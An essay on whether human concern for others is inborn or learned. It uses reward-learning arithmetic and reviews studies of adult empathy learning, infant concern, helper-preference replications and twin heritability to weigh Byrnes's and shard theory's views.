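Byrnes's main example in *Against empathy-by-default* is about food. Liking tofu doesn't make an adult like feta, even though the two look alike and people pick up both with a fork. They taste different, so she forms a separate opinion of each. Byrnes then compares eating tofu himself with watching his friend Ahmed eat it. Both events involve tofu, but only the first requires Byrnes to chew and fills his stomach. A world model that predicts these consequences has to represent the two events differently, and the reward model can then learn a different value for each. Byrnes thinks the same is true of his own comfort and Ahmed's.

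Byrnes grants that spillover can happen briefly. A child who loves tofu may be pleased when she first sees feta, until she takes a bite or somebody tells her it is a different food. Similarly, a baby who likes hugs may for a moment like seeing someone else get one. The baby will keep using much the same concept for both hugs, but Byrnes doubts that the pleasure of watching would last five minutes.

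The delta rule shows how learned care would disappear. Suppose the girl predicts reward from two features, "someone gets a hug" and "it's me", by adding their weights, which both start at 0. The learning rate is 0.5. A hug for her gives her a reward of 1, and a hug for anyone else gives her none. She predicts no reward from her first hug, so the error is 1 and each weight rises to 0.5. She now values her own hugs at 1 and another child's at 0.5.

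Then she sees a boy get a hug. She expected a reward of 0.5 and received nothing, so the weight of "someone gets a hug" falls to 0.25. Her own next hug partly restores it. She expects 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75 and gets 1, so each weight rises by 0.125, and the boy's hug is now worth 0.375 to her. Each further round of one hug for him and one for her reduces that value by another quarter, while the weight of "it's me" climbs towards 1.

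If an inborn drive makes the sight of the boy's hug itself give her a reward of 0.3, that sight's value stops falling at 0.3, because she then gets the reward she expects.

| Rounds after her first hug | Value of the boy's hug if it pays her nothing | Value of the boy's hug if an inborn drive pays 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.375 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 0.12 | 0.35 |
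| 10 | 0.03 | 0.31 |

A lower learning rate slows the decline but does not change where it ends. Spillover could last if the girl's reward model had no access to "it's me". The value she puts on any hug would then swing between about 0.67 after she gets one and 0.33 after the boy does. But unlike real children, she would be as keen to watch a hug as to get one.

The same arithmetic applies to Pope and Turner's smile detector. The two features are "he will be happy" and "I will see him smile". Both are present when the girl helps the boy face to face, but only the first is present when she sends him an anonymous card. If she alternates between the two kinds of help, the value of making him happy unseen falls from 0.5 to 0.375 to 0.28, and she ends up wanting to see smiles. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, an essay on future AI systems that would learn as brains do, Byrnes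 makes the general point that continued learning keeps bringing a learner's motivations closer to its actual rewards, including any errors in those rewards.

Whether unthanked kindness weakens learned care depends on the learning rule. Some rules multiply every change by the reward, so a reward of zero leaves the weights unchanged. Under such a rule, an unthanked kindness would not weaken the care. Recordings from monkeys favour Byrnes's view, since dopamine neurons fire less when an expected reward fails to come.

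One commenter argued that the food example missed how simulation works, and said that someone who enjoys sliding a fork into tofu should also enjoy imagining doing the same with feta. Byrnes agreed, because how tofu feels is good evidence of how feta would feel. But most people pick up tofu because they like its taste, and how the fork slides in has no bearing on how feta tastes. In his view, people transfer a feeling to a new situation only when the reason for the feeling transfers too. If Ahmed's getting punched reminded a sociopath of being punched himself, the sociopath would notice that this punch wasn't going to hurt him and carry on.

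Some reactions to other people seem to survive, though. Byrnes still cringes when he sees someone take an unexpected punch in the stomach. He explains that failing to brace for a real blow is worse than tensing for nothing. Even if a flash in the corner of the eye comes before a real blow only 2% of the time, it is still worth tensing every time, so the brain should learn very little from false alarms. The hug example can include this slower learning by letting disappointments change the weights at a rate of 0.05 instead of 0.5. The boy's hug is then still worth 0.39 after ten rounds, but only about 0.04 after a hundred.

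Weak learning from false alarms could therefore keep spillover going for part of a childhood, though probably not for a lifetime. Byrnes also doubts that such weak learning applies to motivation. He guesses that the brain uses something like 10,000 times as many neurons to judge whether a thought is good or bad as to judge whether to cringe, so the first judgement should be much more discriminating. Punches on television no longer bother him much, and Millidge agrees that people often lose empathy through repeated exposure. They disagree more about what prevents this unlearning when care lasts than about whether it happens.

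### When other people's happiness keeps paying

The commenter who thought that the right surroundings could teach kindness has an answer to the hug example. When the girl's brother gets a hug, their father may be in a good mood, so she is likely to get something too, worth 0.3 on average. The value she assigns to her brother's hug will then hover around 0.3, just as it would with an inborn drive.

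Animals may benefit from each other's happiness in this way. In *Sharing Positive Affective States Amongst Rodents*, Michon, Packheiser and colleagues (2023) review evidence that rodents perceive and share each other's positive states and prefer actions that produce them. They suggest that these tendencies have selfish benefits, since a rodent can gain information by approaching another in a good state. But they offer this as a reason the tendencies evolved, and a benefit that recurred over many generations could have produced an inborn liking as easily as a learned one.

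Unlike an inborn liking, a learned one fades when the benefit ends. If the girl grows up and her brother's good fortune stops bringing her anything, the value she places on it falls from about 0.3 to about 0.02 in ten rounds. With an inborn drive, it would stay at 0.3.

Byrnes argues that people do treat other lessons of childhood this way. When he was a child, it was illegal, dangerous and taboo for him to drive a car, but once he was old enough, he started driving without hesitation. He also dropped his childhood bedtime, hobbies, religious practices and political beliefs. His parents' health and happiness served his interests only until he could support himself, so he sees no reason why a learned concern for them should have lasted when the other lessons did not. He adds that adolescents are notorious for caring little about their parents' well-being even while they still depend on it.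 He also does not see why being nice to parents should turn into being nice to everyone, since he called his parents "mom and dad" but never called everyone he met by those names.

He is equally unconvinced that people are kind because they overgeneralize from occasions when kindness benefits them. Adults who found winter coats useful at home do not wear them in the tropics, and they do not eat a toy train just because it is on their lunch plate.

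The driving example is weaker than it looks, because the young Byrnes probably never valued not driving for its own sake. He was following a rule with an age limit, and children are not taught that they can stop being kind at a certain age. A better comparison is a pupil who came to love music for its own sake because her lessons came with biscuits. Byrnes could reply that she would have given music up by now unless she found it rewarding in itself. That is plausible for music, so the question is again whether people find other people's happiness rewarding in itself.

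The commenter claimed that kindness is still rewarded in adulthood, so adults have nothing to unlearn. This explains kindness that other people will notice. But a learner that can tell tofu from feta can also tell favours that others will hear about from favours that they won't, and it should stop doing the second kind. Yet Batson's students who had imagined Janet's feelings offered her more of their time even in secret. Perhaps secret favours are too rare for most people to learn that they go unrewarded, although people who donate anonymously have many chances to learn this.

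### When an inner reward takes over

In Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's simulation, after the caregiver left, a learned model of her rewards supplied rewards in her place. If something similar gave the girl a reward of 0.3 for the boy's hug, the hug's value would settle at 0.3 and stay there. But this inner reward is itself learned, so it could be unlearned. The simulation protected it from that. A child's brain would need a way to tell whether approval is missing because nobody is there to give it or because the act doesn't deserve it.

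Byrnes also thinks that praise gives a child poor material for building such a model. *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL* compares parents' praise with the reward a child may get from her own thoughts, such as defiant ones. Parents might praise her a few times a day. They cannot see what she is thinking, they sometimes reward her after misbehaviour they failed to notice, and she may find their praise annoying. A thought that she finds rewarding in itself provides that reward at exactly the right moment, perhaps 3,000 times a day. These numbers are only illustrative, but the difference matters because Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's learner started pursuing false rewards when its inner model had too little to learn from.

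Barnett answered that people come to hold some useful rules as moral principles. Byrnes objects that people drop most good habits without hesitation when circumstances change. Someone who usually uses a bookmark, for example, will go without one if the book is too fragile. He argues that the exceptions are habits that affect what other people will think, and concludes that most people have an innate drive to notice the norms of those they admire, adopt them and take pride in following them.

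On this view, norms can be almost anything. If everyone a person admired thought it was cool to hop backwards on one foot, he would probably think so too. Other innate drives, such as wanting friends and disliking pain, gently push a society's norms towards rules that satisfy those drives. A child who learned that sharing is good could then keep sharing when nobody is watching, because she would get a small reward for being someone her friends would admire.

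Barnett agreed that only some useful behaviours become moral ones, and he considered his view compatible with Byrnes's drive to be admired. Their remaining disagreement is mostly about emphasis. Barnett stresses that surroundings determine which principles people adopt, while Byrnes stresses the inborn reward that makes principles worth adopting. Both views can explain why people still follow a rule after the adult who taught it is gone. But if Byrnes is right, the drive to be admired keeps rewarding learned care, so this isn't a case of care lasting without reward.

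### Values that protect themselves

Shard theory offers another reason learned care might last. People act on their current values, and this includes avoiding experiences that would change those values, as many do when they refuse heroin.

Byrnes uses similar reasoning in *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain like model based RL AGI*. A man who loves the moon and learns that a supervillain is about to blow it up would not try to make himself believe that "the moon" is a paper circle taped to his ceiling, because he judges that plan by his present values and it would not save the moon. A reader commented that humans fail at this all the time. Byrnes has also pointed out that a radical teenager may dread becoming conservative, but people are often glad later in life that their desires changed.

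This defence requires a person to foresee the change. A toddler cannot know that watching other children get hugs will make her enjoy it less. Worse, if she likes seeing other children happy, she will look for happy children, and each one who brings her no reward will weaken that liking.

Learned concern might last better as a wish to prevent harm than as pleasure in other people's joy, because people avoid what they dislike and so get few chances to unlearn the dislike. Suppose the girl values another child's fall at −0.5 because her own falls hurt. She may look away when he stumbles, or catch him before he lands. In both cases she does not learn that his fall would have caused her no pain, so the dislike remains. Something similar may help childhood phobias to last, since a man who avoids dogs rarely gets to find out that most of them are harmless. But looking away preserves the dislike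 as well as helping does, so the girl could keep it without growing up to be helpful.

Byrnes lists phobias and regional accents as exceptions to a general rule that people keep learning throughout life. He thinks moving house, changing jobs, falling in love and making new friends lead people to try many ways of living, and that people keep the ones they find most appealing. He cites the large shift in American opinion on gay marriage as evidence that adults don't simply keep the attitudes they grew up with. One reader replied that early experience influences what a person tries later, and that there are so many ways to live that someone who starts with one kind may never try the others, even if nothing prevents it.

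That could be true of an unusual career or an unfamiliar religion. It is less convincing for selfishness because, as Byrnes says, the idea of not doing a kind thing occurs to everyone. A lifelong kind person will have skipped some kindnesses when she was tired or busy and noticed that nothing bad happened to her. If she still prefers to be kind, something other than a lack of alternatives must be keeping her kind.

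### Paying adults to share someone's luck

These arguments rely mostly on everyday examples and simplified learning rules. In several experiments, researchers have tried to change adults' concern for others through learning, and the results show how easily it changes.

For *Reward Association With Mental States Shapes Empathy and Prosocial Behavior* (2025), the psychologists Yi Zhang and Leor Hackel ran four online experiments with 1,500 adults in the United States. Participants saw a cartoon character in scenes such as playing with a dog or falling off a bike. After each scene, a number on the screen showed how much the participant had gained or lost. Some participants tended to gain when the character was happy and lose when it was unhappy, while for others the pattern was reversed.

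Zhang and Hackel then showed new scenes with the same character and no money at stake. Participants who had profited from the character's happiness reported more empathy than those with the opposite payoffs. In *How the Brain Learns to Care*, an account from the researchers' university, Wachtel reports that these participants also worked harder for rewards while looking at the character's positive emotions, and describes the effect as subtle but meaningful.

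In the last experiment, participants chose digital gift cards for the character, knowing which ones the character would like. Sometimes they lost points for choosing the better gift. Those who had learned to associate the character's happiness with gains were more likely to choose it anyway, or took longer before choosing the other card.

This avoids the problem that forced laughter posed for Aronfreed's idea that people learn to enjoy signs of joy. Zhang and Hackel propose that people can attach value directly to the belief that someone is happy, whatever the evidence for it. The new scenes support this, because participants had never earned anything from the events in them. The gift cards also show that the learned value can affect choices when acting on it means giving something up.

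These experiments provide less evidence about whether the value would last. The feeling persisted in unpaid scenes within the same experiments, but nobody followed it for the years that Byrnes's argument concerns. Leaving out the payment may also teach participants less than paying zero. A participant who sees no number can treat the scene as a break from the game, much as Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's learner treated the caregiver's absence as missing information. A harder test would keep the number on the screen and leave it unchanged through hundreds of happy scenes. If Byrnes is right, the extra empathy should then shrink.

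One group had reason to welcome the character's happiness and the other had reason to resent it, so part of the difference between them may also come from ill will in the second group. This fits the possibility that the same learning can produce spite.

### Learning from a stranger's help

*How learning shapes the empathic brain* (Hein, Engelmann and colleagues, 2016) tested a more usual reason than money to care about somebody, one closer to ordinary gratitude. The researchers recruited 40 young Swiss men and analysed data from 38. Each participant first lay in a brain scanner and watched two other men, one of Swiss and one of Balkan descent, apparently receive painful shocks. The left anterior insula, part of a region that responds both to one's own pain and to the sight of others' pain, reacted more strongly when the Swiss man seemed to be hurt.

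Then the participant expected shocks himself. In each of 20 trials, another man could give up five Swiss francs to spare him, and did so 15 times. The helper had a typical Balkan name for 20 participants and a typical Swiss one for 18. Afterwards the participants watched two new men, one from each group, receive shocks. The insula's response to the Balkan man's pain had increased in participants who had been helped by a Balkan stranger. It had not changed significantly in the others, who had received just as much help.

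Hein and colleagues explain this with prediction errors. Participants expected less of the Balkan helper, so his help surprised them more. Hein's team modelled the learning with the delta rule, using a learning rate of 0.3 and a scale on which help counts as 54 and a refusal as 6. A participant who started with an impression of 30 would have an error of 24 the first time he got help, and his expectation would rise by 7.2. The second time, his error would be 16.8. Someone who started at 45 would have a first error of 9.

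Most of the learning should therefore happen early, and the results fit this. How strongly a man's insula responded to prediction errors in the first five trials predicted how much his empathy-related response later changed, and the remaining trials added almost nothing. Hein and colleagues report that this explained 62.5% of the variation, but their regression figures imply about 39%, and the analysis covered only 20 men. They found that one or two experiences of help were enough to predict the change, though they advise against taking the exact number seriously.

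The effect extended to a man who had never helped the participant, although he belonged to the helper's group. This is relevant to Byrnes's doubt that kindness towards parents would extend to everyone. Hein and colleagues measured the effect in the same scanning session and say that their set-up did not allow a second test for long-term effects. They also did not test whether the participants became more willing to help. The insula response did correlate with how much empathic concern the men reported on a questionnaire, but only modestly (r = 0.39).

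Byrnes could accept all of this. In his compassion/spite circuit, repeated good experiences with someone shift that person's status towards "friend", and the inborn part of the circuit then produces sympathy. On this account, receiving help from a Balkan stranger would change whom the participant sympathises with but would not teach him to sympathise.

### Learning from a stranger's reactions

People can also pick up concern without receiving anything. Zhou, Han and colleagues (2024), in *The social transmission of empathy relies on observational reinforcement learning*, ran four studies with young women in Beijing and analysed data from 52 to 56 of them in each. The women watched videos of a hand receiving painful or painless electrical stimulation and rated how bad they felt, from 0 to 100. Next, before giving their own rating, they saw how another woman had supposedly rated the same kind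 of video. A computer program generated her ratings, which for painful videos averaged 15 points above the participant's own starting average in one group and 15 points below it in the other.

Over 48 trials, the participants' ratings moved towards the ones they saw. The change persisted when Zhou and colleagues then showed them a new person in pain without anybody else's ratings. In the brain-scanning study, the left anterior insula also responded more strongly than before in the first group and less strongly in the second.

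Zhou and colleagues tested whether the women were copying numbers or trying to look good. When participants believed that the ratings came from a computer, they learned to predict those ratings equally well, but their own ratings shifted less. The effect also appeared when participants were alone and when nobody asked them to predict the other woman's rating. Participants' scores on questionnaires about conformity and social desirability did not predict how much their ratings shifted.

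In the scanner study, participants also said how long they would be willing to spend comforting the person in pain, up to an hour. Among women who had seen strong reactions, the average offer rose from 20.8 to 26.1 minutes. Among those who had seen weak reactions, it did not change significantly, even though their empathy ratings had fallen. Within each group, however, the change in a woman's ratings predicted the change in her offer, so the women whose ratings fell most tended to be those who cut their offers most or raised them least. These were only stated intentions, and Zhou and colleagues say researchers still need to study helping in real life.

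No reward for caring appears anywhere in this procedure. The prediction error is the gap between the reaction a participant expected from the other woman and the reaction she saw. In simplified form, the model for the participant's own rating is

rating = starting average + W · (latest error + γ · error before that + γ² · error before that + …)

where W is how strongly errors affect her and γ, between 0 and 1, is how slowly their influence fades. If γ were 0.9, an error would have only 12% of its original influence after 20 more trials. The formula describes how other people's reactions move someone's empathy, but gives no reason to expect the change to last after those people have gone. The new videos came in the same session, so they cannot settle whether it does.

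The findings fit the view that other people teach care, since a child surrounded by sympathetic adults would keep seeing stronger reactions than her own. They fit equally well with Byrnes's drive to follow norms. In either case, her concern may last because the people around her keep showing concern.

### What adults can show about where care comes from

The adults in these experiments already had many years of learning, along with whatever social drives they were born with. The women in Beijing felt bad about the painful videos before they saw anyone else's ratings, and the Swiss men responded to a countryman's pain before anyone had helped them. The experiments changed how much they responded and to whom, but don't show how much a person who had never cared about anybody would learn from the same treatment.

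Even Zhang and Hackel's participants already knew what it was like to be glad for someone. Payment may have given the character's happiness a value it had lacked, or made the character seem like a friend and so drawn on sympathy they already had. These explanations predict different results if payment depends on something with no emotional significance, such as which way the character is facing. If learning from reward is enough, people should come to want the character to face left as readily as they come to want it to be happy, and both wishes should fade at the same rate once people can see that the payments are zero. If the wish for the character's happiness lasts longer, something other than learning from reward is supporting it.

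In adults, that support could still come from either an inborn drive or the lasting effects of a childhood in which kindness was rewarded. An experiment on adults also can't detect the spillover that Byrnes allows for, because he expects it to appear and disappear in very early childhood. To separate what people are born with from what they have learned, researchers need participants who have had much less time to learn.

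## Whether concern for others is inborn

Babies have had far less time to learn than the adults in those experiments. In their 2022 essay, Pope and Turner infer that babies have no recognisable values until they have at least a rudimentary world model, because a child cannot value something before she can represent it.

If shard theory's account is right, newborns should respond to other people only in ways that require no idea of what another person feels, such as reflexes or a preference for looking at faces. Wanting someone else to feel better should come later. This prediction is loose because the essay does not say how good the world model has to be or when babies have one that good, so a defender could choose three months or ten. But if babies a few days old tried to comfort one another, that would be strong evidence against the account.

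If identical twins are more alike than fraternal twins in how much they care about others, genes probably influence that concern. The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued in 2022 that shard theory is inconsistent with findings of this kind.

### Crying at another baby's cry

Newborns cry when they hear another newborn crying. In 1976 Abraham Sagi and Martin Hoffman reported that infants about 34 hours old cried more at a recording of a newborn's cry than at an artificial cry or silence. *The role of empathy in shared intentionality* describes several studies in which other infants' crying distressed newborns more than various control sounds did.

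Psychoanalysts thought that a newborn might cry because she could not tell another baby's distress from her own. *Prosocial and Aggressive Behavior* cites experiments that make this less likely, since newborns responded differently to recordings of their own crying and of another infant's. But they may be able to tell the two cries apart by sound, as one tells two voices apart, without knowing that somebody else is unhappy.

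An inborn reaction explains why newborns cry when they hear other newborns cry better than a learned link does. Heyes suggests that the reaction could be learned, and a baby of 34 hours may have had enough experience to learn it. She has had perhaps a dozen feeds and has cried before most of them. At a learning rate of 0.1, a dozen pairings of crying with discomfort would bring the link between them to about 72% of its full strength. But the cry she has heard most often while uncomfortable is her own, so a learned link should make her respond strongly to that cry. In a 1982 study by Grace Martin and Russell Clark, newborns whose average age was less than a day cried at another newborn's cry and hardly responded to recordings of their own.

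A newborn who cries on hearing another baby cry shows emotional contagion at most. She does nothing to help the other baby, and some psychologists doubt that she catches a feeling at all, since she may just find the noise unpleasant. Pope and Turner can therefore treat her crying as another reflex.

If the sound of crying is unpleasant from birth, that would affect what a child learns later. No longer hearing it would be a primary reward, and one that involves other people. This relief could reinforce a two-year-old's offering a toy to a crying child, but it could also reinforce leaving the room.

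### Concern before the first birthday

A 2011 study by Ronit Roth-Hanania, Maayan Davidov and Carolyn Zahn-Waxler found that some infants looked concerned about another person's distress at eight months. Psychologists had long assumed that children could not feel concern for others until their second year. The researchers observed 37 infants repeatedly between 8 and 16 months. The infants' mothers pretended to hurt themselves, and the infants also watched a recording of a crying baby. Even at eight months, some infants also seemed to investigate, for instance by looking back and forth between the mother's face and the place she had supposedly hurt, which researchers call hypothesis testing. Both responses increased gradually with age. Attempts to help were rare in the first year but became much more common in the second, and infants who had shown more empathy early on tended to help more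 later.

Davidov and another group of colleagues followed 165 Israeli infants from three to 18 months of age, and reported in 2021 that they could detect concern at three months. *Early empathy development* extends this work to Uganda and the UK. In both countries, some nine-month-olds showed concern, and a few tried to comfort the person in distress. The infants behaved similarly although mothers in the two countries had different attitudes to raising children. Two countries are too few to show that the pattern is universal, but an earlier comparison of 19-month-olds in Germany and India also found no difference.

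These infants rarely became upset themselves, which suggests they were not simply catching the distress. But the researchers had to infer concern from faces and sounds. A baby with a furrowed brow may be puzzled, and one who looks from a finger to a face may only be curious. Hypothesis testing on its own is stronger evidence of attention than of concern. Comforting is harder to explain as puzzlement or curiosity, but researchers saw it least often.

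Three months is also long enough to learn a lot. By then a baby has had around 700 feeds. If she is awake for eight hours a day, Heyes's figures imply that she spends about five of them face to face with a caregiver, and that during this time either the baby or the caregiver matches the other's behaviour about once a minute. That makes roughly 300 matches a day, or more than 25,000 in three months. Even a tenth of that would be plenty for learning by the delta rule. A baby who has often seen a sad face while she was sad might learn to look sad when her mother does.

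However, a three-month-old cannot fetch a toy or pat a shoulder, so nobody's smile can have rewarded her for helping. In Pope and Turner's example, the adult's concern for children grows out of rewarded acts of helping. If three-month-olds really are concerned about others, their concern must have started in some other way, perhaps as spillover, from copied expressions, or from an inborn drive. Reward could then have built on it as the child became able to help, which would fit the rise in helping during the second year.

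The same findings are some evidence against the view that spillover alone explains care. If children soon unlearn spillover, as Byrnes expects, their concern should be weaker at 16 months than at eight, but Roth-Hanania and colleagues found that it grew. This doesn't rule out the view, because the infants may have lost some spillover while getting better at understanding what they saw.

Byrnes's account does not require concern at birth either. A baby has to learn what her own feelings are like before her brain can use them to read somebody else's. The account would fit concern that first appears at three months or at nine months.

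### Whether infants prefer helpers

A more famous experiment seemed to show that infants judge how people treat each other. In 2007 Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed infants a wooden shape with eyes as it tried to climb a hill. Another shape pushed it up from below, and a third pushed it back down. The infants were then offered the two shapes that had done the pushing, and 14 of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds reached for the one that had pushed the climber up. The preference disappeared when the object on the hill had no eyes and did not move by itself.

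Other researchers suggested a simpler explanation, that the infants might have liked whichever shape they saw with the climber when it bounced up and down at the top of the hill. In 2012, Damian Scarf and colleagues changed where the climber bounced, and their ten-month-olds chose the shape that came with the bouncing, even if that shape had hindered the climber. Hamlin replied that the climber's eyes in Scarf's version did not point up the hill, so the infants may not have realised what it was trying to do.

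Attempts to repeat the original finding have had mixed results. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, tested infants aged 14 to 16 months with animated films, after getting detailed advice on the procedure from Hamlin. Of the 32 infants, 16 reached for the helper.

The largest replication attempt came from ManyBabies, a consortium of laboratories that repeat influential infant experiments together. For *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025), 37 laboratories on five continents tested 1,018 infants aged between 5.5 and 10.5 months and could use the data from 567. In the version with a climber, 49.34% of infants chose the helper. In the version with a lifeless object, 55.85% chose the shape that had pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from chance or from the other.

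The sample was large enough to detect a much weaker preference for helpers than the 93% found in the 2007 experiment. If 60% of infants really did prefer helpers, a result as low as 49% would be very unlikely, even if only half of the 567 infants saw the climber.

Infants may still prefer helpers in other situations. In *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, 11-month-olds looked longer at the helper in a story about a ball. The paper suggests that the ball story may produce a stronger effect than the hill story, and that looking may be a more sensitive measure than reaching, because each infant reaches only once. But the infants had trouble judging characters who sometimes helped and sometimes hindered. A review of ManyBabies' first decade, *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, concludes that some findings about infants replicate well and others do not,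 and that current methods have weaknesses that larger samples alone will not fix.

Even the original result would be little evidence of concern for others. An infant could prefer the helper without caring what happened to the climber, as an adult may want a reliable plumber without worrying about the plumber's other customers. The infant could also have learned this preference, because by six months other people have picked her up, fed her and cleaned her thousands of times, and she could have learned from this that helpful people are good to have around. The failure to repeat the finding removes an argument for inborn moral judgement, but doesn't affect the studies of concern.

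### What heritability measures

Researchers study infants to learn how early concern for others appears, and twins to learn why some children show more of it than others. In behaviour genetics, heritability is the share of a trait's total variance in a population that is genetic, as Gamma and Liebrenz explain in *Rethinking heritability*. Variance measures how much people differ, so a heritability of 0.5 means that genetic differences account for half of the variance in that population. It does not mean that genes produced half of any one child's kindness.

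Researchers usually estimate heritability by comparing twins. Identical twins share essentially all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If both kinds of twins grow up in equally similar surroundings, then the simplest estimates are

heritability = 2 × (correlation for identical twins − correlation for fraternal twins)

shared environment = correlation for identical twins − heritability

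The shared environment is whatever makes twins alike apart from their genes, such as their parents' rules. All other non-genetic variation, including measurement error, counts as non-shared environment. If identical twins' kindness scores correlate at 0.6 and fraternal twins' at 0.4, heritability is 0.4, the shared environment accounts for 0.2 of the variation and the non-shared environment accounts for the remaining 0.4.

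Heritability is a poor guide to whether a trait is inborn. Genes give people two legs, but the heritability of leg number is close to zero because most differences come from accidents. A drive to care that everybody had to the same degree would also have a heritability of zero. Conversely, a taste that people acquire entirely through experience can be highly heritable if genes affect which experiences they have or how much they enjoy them. One reader of *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL* gave the example of a child whose genes make him small and weak. Rough games are more dangerous for him, so he learns to be more fearful, although no gene acts on his fears directly.

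Something similar could happen with kindness. A baby with an attractive smile may get more smiles back, and so have more chances to learn that other people's happiness is rewarding. Her identical twin would have the same smile and get the same extra chances, so researchers doing a twin study would count the twins' kindness as genetic even though they learned it.

### Twins, empathy and callousness

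In 2006, Ariel Knafo and Robert Plomin examined parents' ratings of thousands of young British twins. At age two, genes accounted for about 32% of the variance in prosocial behaviour, such as sharing and helping, and the environment the twins shared accounted for 47%. By age seven, these figures were 61% and 3%. Under the simple formulas above, the correlation would have fallen from 0.79 to 0.64 between identical twins, and from 0.63 to about 0.34 between fraternal twins.

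Parents' ratings are an imperfect measure, because a mother who thinks well of everybody may give both twins high scores, which makes the shared environment look more important than it is. But Knafo and a different group of colleagues found a similar trend in 2008 when they directly observed 409 pairs of twins between 14 and 36 months old while the children's mothers and the experimenters pretended to be in pain. Genetic influences on empathy grew over this period and shared environmental ones shrank. Children who showed more empathy also tended to help more, but this link was mainly environmental. This fits Heyes's view that people learn largely from experience what to do about a feeling they have caught from someone else.

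Later estimates of heritability are also substantial. Knafo-Noam and colleagues (2015) studied 449 pairs of seven-year-old Israeli twins and found that sharing, kindness, helping and concern tended to occur together. They estimated that the common factor behind these traits was 69% heritable. Lior Abramson and colleagues (2020) combined earlier twin studies and estimated the heritability of emotional empathy, which includes sharing another's feelings and feeling concern, at about 48%. For cognitive empathy, or understanding what others feel, the estimate was about 27%, and here the shared environment also played some part.

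Studies that measure DNA directly give lower figures. In a 2018 study of nearly 47,000 customers of a genetic testing company, common genetic variants accounted for about 11% of the variance in self-reported empathy. Such studies miss rare variants, and twin studies may overestimate genetic effects if identical twins have more similar experiences than fraternal twins do. The true figure is uncertain but unlikely to be zero.

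Some children rarely feel guilty, show little emotion and seem indifferent to other people's feelings. Psychologists call these callous-unemotional traits. In 2005 Essi Viding and colleagues studied teachers' ratings of 3,687 pairs of seven-year-old twins. They estimated that genes accounted for 67% of the difference between children with very high levels of these traits and other children, and found no effect of the environment that twins share. Antisocial behaviour was also much more heritable among children with the traits (81%) than among antisocial children without them (30%).

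The strongest evidence for an inborn contribution to caring seems to come from a 2016 study by Luke Hyde and colleagues of 561 families who had adopted a child in infancy. Children whose biological mothers had a history of antisocial behaviour showed more callous-unemotional behaviour at 27 months, although they had little or no contact with those mothers. The link was weaker if the adoptive mother often praised and encouraged the child. Shared genes cannot explain her influence, because she was not related to the child, but an easy child may also attract more praise. Perhaps praise made up for a weaker response to other people. The children were young, and the effect may have faded later.

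### Miller's case against shard theory

In *The heritability of human values*, Miller argues that shard theory is close to a "Blank Slate" view of human nature, in which people inherit a few simple rewards and learn the rest. He acknowledges that no serious version of this view makes the mind completely blank, but he objects that Pope and Turner give genes too small a role. He cites a review of twin studies in which almost 18,000 human traits had an average heritability of 0.49. He also lists many heritable values, including prosociality, moral intuitions, sensitivity to injustice, religiosity and political conservatism.

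He thinks the rise in genetic influence with age is especially damaging. If genes set up a few reward circuits before birth and experience did everything afterwards, he argues, genetic influence should decline as children grow up. Instead, genetic influence on intelligence rises from about 20% in infancy to about 80% in adulthood, and he notes a similar rise for prosocial behaviour between the ages of two and seven. Some heritable values, such as what people look for in a partner, also appear only after puberty.

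Miller adds that genes influence the structure of the whole brain, including how the regions of the cortex connect, and he takes this to contradict the claim that the cortex starts out random. He also rejects Turner's argument that genes cannot locate learned concepts. He says genes can build a spine without access to its design because evolution kept the variants that produced better spines, and that it could have produced a fear of death in the same way.

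The reply to the point about spines is that it confuses whether evolution can favour people who avoid dying, which it certainly can, with how genes bring this about in a brain that has to learn what death is. Turner was asking the second question. One commenter contrasted the blink reflex, which babies have at birth, with the desire for banknotes, which nobody is born with. Turner agreed with Miller that evolution has shaped people to avoid danger, and denied only that genes can specify a circuit that fires when, and only when, someone thinks about death.

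Miller answered that animals have evolved many ways to avoid death, such as the extra eyes that jumping spiders use to detect predators behind them. He concluded that the details of brain development do not restrict evolution much. Turner asked whether anyone would notice the difference between a world in which genes could target abstract ideas and one in which they had to work indirectly. If evolution could produce much the same behaviour either way, we cannot tell from animals' behaviour which world we live in. This is a fair answer, but it also means that much of human and animal behaviour is not evidence for Turner's view.

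### How genes could shape care without coding for it

Pope was surprised that Miller took shard theory for a blank-slate theory. Pope sees it as a theory of how genes influence values, not how much. It does not predict any particular heritability, though it probably rules out extreme genetic determinism.

Genes could do this by setting the strength of rewards, as they might for the taste of sugar. Pope thinks the domestication of foxes shows that inborn rewards vary between individuals, because otherwise breeders could not have selected for tameness. Genes could also affect how much a baby looks at faces, and so how much she learns about people. Another commenter pointed to learning rates and the balance between curiosity and other rewards. Both probably vary between people, and engineers set them by hand in artificial networks.

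A cortex that starts out random need not be uniform. Byrnes compared it to an artificial network for recognising images. Before such a network has learned anything, its layers already connect in a particular order, and nearby parts of the picture go to nearby units. Turner likewise thought that a random start was compatible with genetic influences on the cortex's wiring, and that shard theory was compatible with inborn rewards that differ by sex or change with age. Byrnes gave the example of sex drive, which increases at puberty without learning.

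Pope and Byrnes both offer an explanation for the rise in heritability. An untrained artificial learner acts at random, whatever its reward function, and its behavior comes to reflect that function only as it learns. Byrnes illustrated the same point with Alice, whose inborn rewards would make authoritarian ideas appealing to her. If a sheltered childhood keeps her from meeting those ideas, she will not be an authoritarian child, but as an adult she is more likely to come across them and find that she likes them. *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL* argues that this is a major reason why adult personalities are heritable and why the effects of parenting tend to fade once children leave home.

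The delta rule produces this pattern. Suppose that a girl's family gives her an initial value s for making others happy, and that her own reward circuits pay her r whenever she does so. With a learning rate of 0.1, after k such occasions the value is

V = 0.9^k · s + (1 − 0.9^k) · r

Now imagine many children. Let s depend only on the child's home and r only on her genes, with the two equally variable and unrelated to each other. The proportion of the variance in V that comes from genes is then

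(1 − 0.9^k)² / [(1 − 0.9^k)² + (0.9^k)²]

| Occasions since infancy | Proportion of variance due to genes |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 5 | 32% |
| 10 | 78% |
| 20 | 98% |

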